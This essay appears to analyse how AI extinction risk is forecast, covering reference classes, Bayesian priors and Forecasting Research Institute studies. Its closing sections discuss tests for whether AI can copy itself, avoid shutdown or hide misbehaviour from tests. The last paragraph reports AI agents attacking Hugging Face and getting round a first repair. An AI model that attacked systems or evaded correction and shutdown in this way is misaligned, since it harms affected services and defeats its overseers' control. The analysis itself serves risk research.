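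Estimates of the risk from product defects depend heavily on what counts as a failure. The highest figure, 58.5 per cent, is the share of car models that manufacturers recall for any reason within fifty years. The lowest, about 1 in 5 billion, is a rough estimate of the chance that contaminated meat kills someone. Neither figure measures how often a flaw in an AI system would be serious enough to end the human race.

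The method of averaging also changes the estimate. If one class gives a risk of 10 per cent and another gives 0.001 per cent, their ordinary average is about 5 per cent, almost all of it from the larger figure. Their geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together, is 0.1 per cent. Freitas-Groff's classes average about 4 per cent by the ordinary method and about 0.03 per cent by a version of the geometric mean, a more than hundredfold difference.

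He was surprised that AI seemed much more likely to gain control of resources than to kill everyone. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would control ran from 5 to 60 per cent, with averages of 16 to 26 per cent. Humans took over much of the world's land without exterminating most other species, and governments and companies control much wealth without exterminating anybody. However, governments and companies consist of people, and people may give up resources to them more willingly than to an AI. AI could also manage a large part of the economy while people still told it what to do. The estimated share of resources is therefore not a probability of existential catastrophe, though some of the futures it covers would be existential catastrophes.

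Some people object that this sort of forecasting becomes "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff agreed that this happens but argued that the exercise still shows which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his results, only the loss of the large mammals gave a chance of human extinction above about one half. Anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than not must either rely on that case or have reasons other than base rates. Most of his other classes gave low figures, but several were still far too high for a government to ignore.

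### What past inventions can show

Sceptics often point out that no invention has ever wiped out humanity. But an observed rate of zero does not mean that the risk is zero, just as a family that has never been flooded may still be at risk of flooding. A forecaster can avoid equating the two by starting with a prior estimate of the risk and adjusting it to fit the record.

Freitas-Groff used a Beta prior, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate is before the forecaster looks at the record. Its shape depends on two numbers, a and b, which work like imaginary past cases: a extinctions and b survivals. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next such invention causes one is

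a / (a + b + n)

He set a and b at 0.5, a common choice known as the Jeffreys prior. The formula then becomes 0.5 / (n + 1), so 81 inventions give 0.5 / 82, or about 0.6 per cent. Another common choice, the uniform prior, treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible. It sets a and b at 1, so the formula becomes 1 / (n + 2), and the same 81 inventions give 1 / 83, or 1.2 per cent.

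| What counts as a precedent | n | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every threatening invention | 81 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Broad categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5% | 9% |
| A stricter count | 7 | 6% | 11% |
| Nuclear weapons only | 1 | 25% | 33% |
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The first three counts follow from Freitas-Groff's results. He went through a list of historic inventions and picked those for which he could make up a story ending in something like extinction. Grouping similar inventions left about nine categories. For the stricter count, he looked at the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly describe as extinction risks, and assumed that a similar share of past inventions would have seemed as threatening.

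A stricter definition of a threat raises the estimate because it removes cases that humanity survived. If AI has no precedent, no cases remain, and both priors give a risk of 50 per cent. That figure is the average of each prior and contains no information about AI.

The prior also matters a great deal when there are many cases. No real extinctions have happened, so the numerator consists entirely of the imaginary extinction assumed in the prior. If a forecaster began with 0.01 of an imaginary extinction and 0.99 of an imaginary survival, the estimate after 81 inventions would be 0.01 / 82, or about 0.012 per cent, a fiftieth of Freitas-Groff's figure. That prior is arguably more sensible, as it is hard to believe that the first threatening invention had an even chance of killing everyone. Freitas-Groff agreed that his estimates for this class were probably too high, partly because they ignored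 how long humanity had already survived.

The record is more useful for ruling out high rates. If each of the 81 inventions on the longer list had a 5.5 per cent chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.945 to the power of 81, or about 1 per cent, so a rate that high is hard to reconcile with that list. With only seven inventions, the rate would have to be about 48 per cent for survival to be equally unlikely. Survivorship bias and the assumption that all the inventions carry the same risk weaken even this conclusion. The assumption may not hold for self-learning AI, because none of the earlier inventions could make plans.

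### Why forecasters disagree

Professional forecasters and people who study AI must also choose which class of precedents to use. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that tests prediction methods, compared the two groups in a tournament between June and October 2022. The 169 participants included experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, as well as superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading others.

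The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster put these chances at 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts put the chance that it would cause extinction at 3 per cent, while superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds.

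The experts were not a typical sample of their professions. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has worried about AI for years, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out before the end. The wording of a question can also affect the answers. In a separate survey of the public, estimates were about a million times lower when the Institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. One of its employees expected professionals to be less affected by the wording, but even a much smaller effect could account for much of a low estimate.

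To find out why people who worry about AI disagree with sceptics, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 of each for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls in the spring of 2023. It published the findings in 2024 as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The worried group consisted of experts recommended by effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

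The median worried participant initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 per cent. By the end, the figures were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent. Many participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. The subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), describes the work as exploring the limits of this kind of collaboration.

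The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's case. Laziness and misunderstanding therefore do not explain the result well. The two groups also agreed that very capable AI was likely, both putting the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90 per cent.

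The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2045, while the sceptics expected this around 2450. The sceptics also thought AI systems would develop dangerous goals less often, that killing every human would remain hard even for a very advanced AI, and that society would respond better to the danger.

These differences reflected the precedents each group started from. The sceptics tended to begin with the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group began with what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, the only case that gave Freitas-Groff a very high figure. So the two groups had largely chosen their reference classes before they began to discuss AI.

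The sceptics also distrusted long arguments about the future, with good reason, since an argument with five independent steps, each 80 per cent likely to be right, has only a 33 per cent chance of being right throughout. But the worried group began the summary of its case with the point that humanity would need many things to go right to survive. If safety depends on five independent things that are each 80 per cent likely, the chance of safety is also 33 per cent. The same calculation can therefore support either side, depending on which outcome is treated as the default.

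The gap narrowed when the researchers asked about a much longer period and a wider range of harms. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics a 30 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Someone who is sceptical about the risk this century may therefore still be quite pessimistic about AI.

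### What forecasters got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. AI had progressed much faster than most participants expected. On four measures of its progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts 24.6 per cent. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent.

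The participants underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. They expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as they did.

Expecting things to stay the same was generally a good strategy. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that predicted no change, or another that continued the existing trend. This partly supports the sceptics' starting point, but many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, which suit such formulas. The no-change formula would also have been wrong about the Olympiad.

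Experts did better than superforecasters on AI, but the researchers found almost no relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of existential risk. These results therefore do not yet show whose long-range view to trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported the same mistake again in 2026. Experts had been asked how well the best AI would do on a set of hard programming problems, and their median forecast was 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, and the Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

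The Forecasting Research Institute's latest estimates of the danger, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), come from a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years in two scenarios. In the first, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the second, it can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

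| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These medians show how much the estimated risk depends on the speed of progress. They are not estimates of extinction, so they do not show that experts have become more or less worried since 2022. Suppose someone gives the rapid world a 20 per cent chance and otherwise expects the slow one. The overall risk by 2100 is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 per cent. If the chance of rapid progress is raised to 60 per cent, the overall risk becomes 6.8 per cent. Forecasters who keep underestimating progress may therefore also be underestimating the danger, if they are right about how the two are connected.

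The experts agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed hundreds of millions of people. The median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance of this smaller disaster higher, at 70 per cent.

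### Predictions over a century

Some forecasters try to avoid choosing a reference class by extending a long trend. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, found that this method has produced both overestimates and underestimates. The American historian Henry Adams had noticed how regularly coal production doubled, and in 1909 he concluded that human thought was speeding up in the same way. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, to the growth in internet use. The curve implied that use would level off at about 72 per cent of the population, but about 92 per cent of Americans now use the internet.

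Modis had offered his figure as an illustration. Two hand-picked failures cannot show how often long-range predictions go wrong, but they are enough to show that no simple correction works, because someone who had learned from Adams to expect every curve to flatten would have repeated Modis's mistake.

Choosing a curve also means choosing a reference class. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off, but argues that each gives way to a better one, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Modis expects overall progress to level off too. Both views fit the history so far, and Fisher and Severini think the disagreement is philosophical. They identify three questions they believe science cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stagnate.

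That goes too far for the third question, at least over the next few years. Economists have estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the number of researchers must double in that time to keep progress steady. If AI can add enough research to outweigh this decline, progress could accelerate, and companies can measure whether it does. But Fisher and Severini are right that claiming a transformation is inevitable requires much more proof than claiming it is possible. They also warn that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling, because companies that expect somebody to build such AI have a reason to race to build it first.

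### Whether anything could refute the claim

Some critics make a more basic complaint, that people who say "AI is different" have an answer to every precedent. If a sceptic points out that rulers controlled enslaved populations for centuries, they reply that slaves had human goals and limited power. If told that AI companies still employ programmers and wait for chips, they reply that a more capable system would find a way round such limits. The system they describe doesn't exist yet and has no fixed design, so they can always say it differs from a precedent in whatever way they need.

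The critics add that abstract reasoning about society has a poor record. Economists still disagree about how much the internet added to economic output, even though it has already happened and they have the figures, so the effects of a machine that nobody has built should be even harder to predict.

Defenders reply that some questions cannot be answered from history. Past technologies may be a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI. But electricity and television never had a way to take over all mental work, so the fact that they didn't is hardly evidence about whether AI will. On such questions, people have to reason about mechanisms because nothing better is available.

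Both points are fair, but both sides can go further by making predictions. A mechanism can be tested if its supporters say beforehand what it should produce, as Hansen did when he forecast the cooling that followed Mount Pinatubo's eruption. Pointing out a difference between AI and an earlier case is reasonable when the difference leads to a prediction, but evasive when someone thinks of it only after finding that the precedent counts against their view.

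Sceptics can avoid refutation just as easily. They can blame every accident on poor security, a badly designed test or the usual troubles of a new technology, and keep saying that no AI has caused an extinction until it is too late to prevent one.

There would be less reason to consider AI uniquely dangerous if successively more capable models all stayed within their limits, in tests that could have caught a skilled attempt to cheat. The same is true if safeguards developed on weaker agents continued to work on stronger ones, or if AI did most of the work of AI research without speeding up progress. The opposite results would weaken the sceptics' case, especially if stronger agents began to hide misbehaviour that weaker ones had shown openly.

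The participants in the 2023 study had already named some tests of this kind. One of the most useful was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, while its absence after several more years of progress would reassure the more worried group. But the best of these questions would on average close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two groups. Another informative question was whether other forecasters would change their minds, which suggests that people's estimates depend partly on what other forecasters think.

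The attack on Hugging Face meets part of the sceptics' test, because the agents got round OpenAI's first repair. But the agents did not show they could survive a determined attempt to shut them down. A sceptic who had asked for a real demonstration should therefore be more worried than before July, but less worried than if the agents had copied themselves to outside computers and kept running there.
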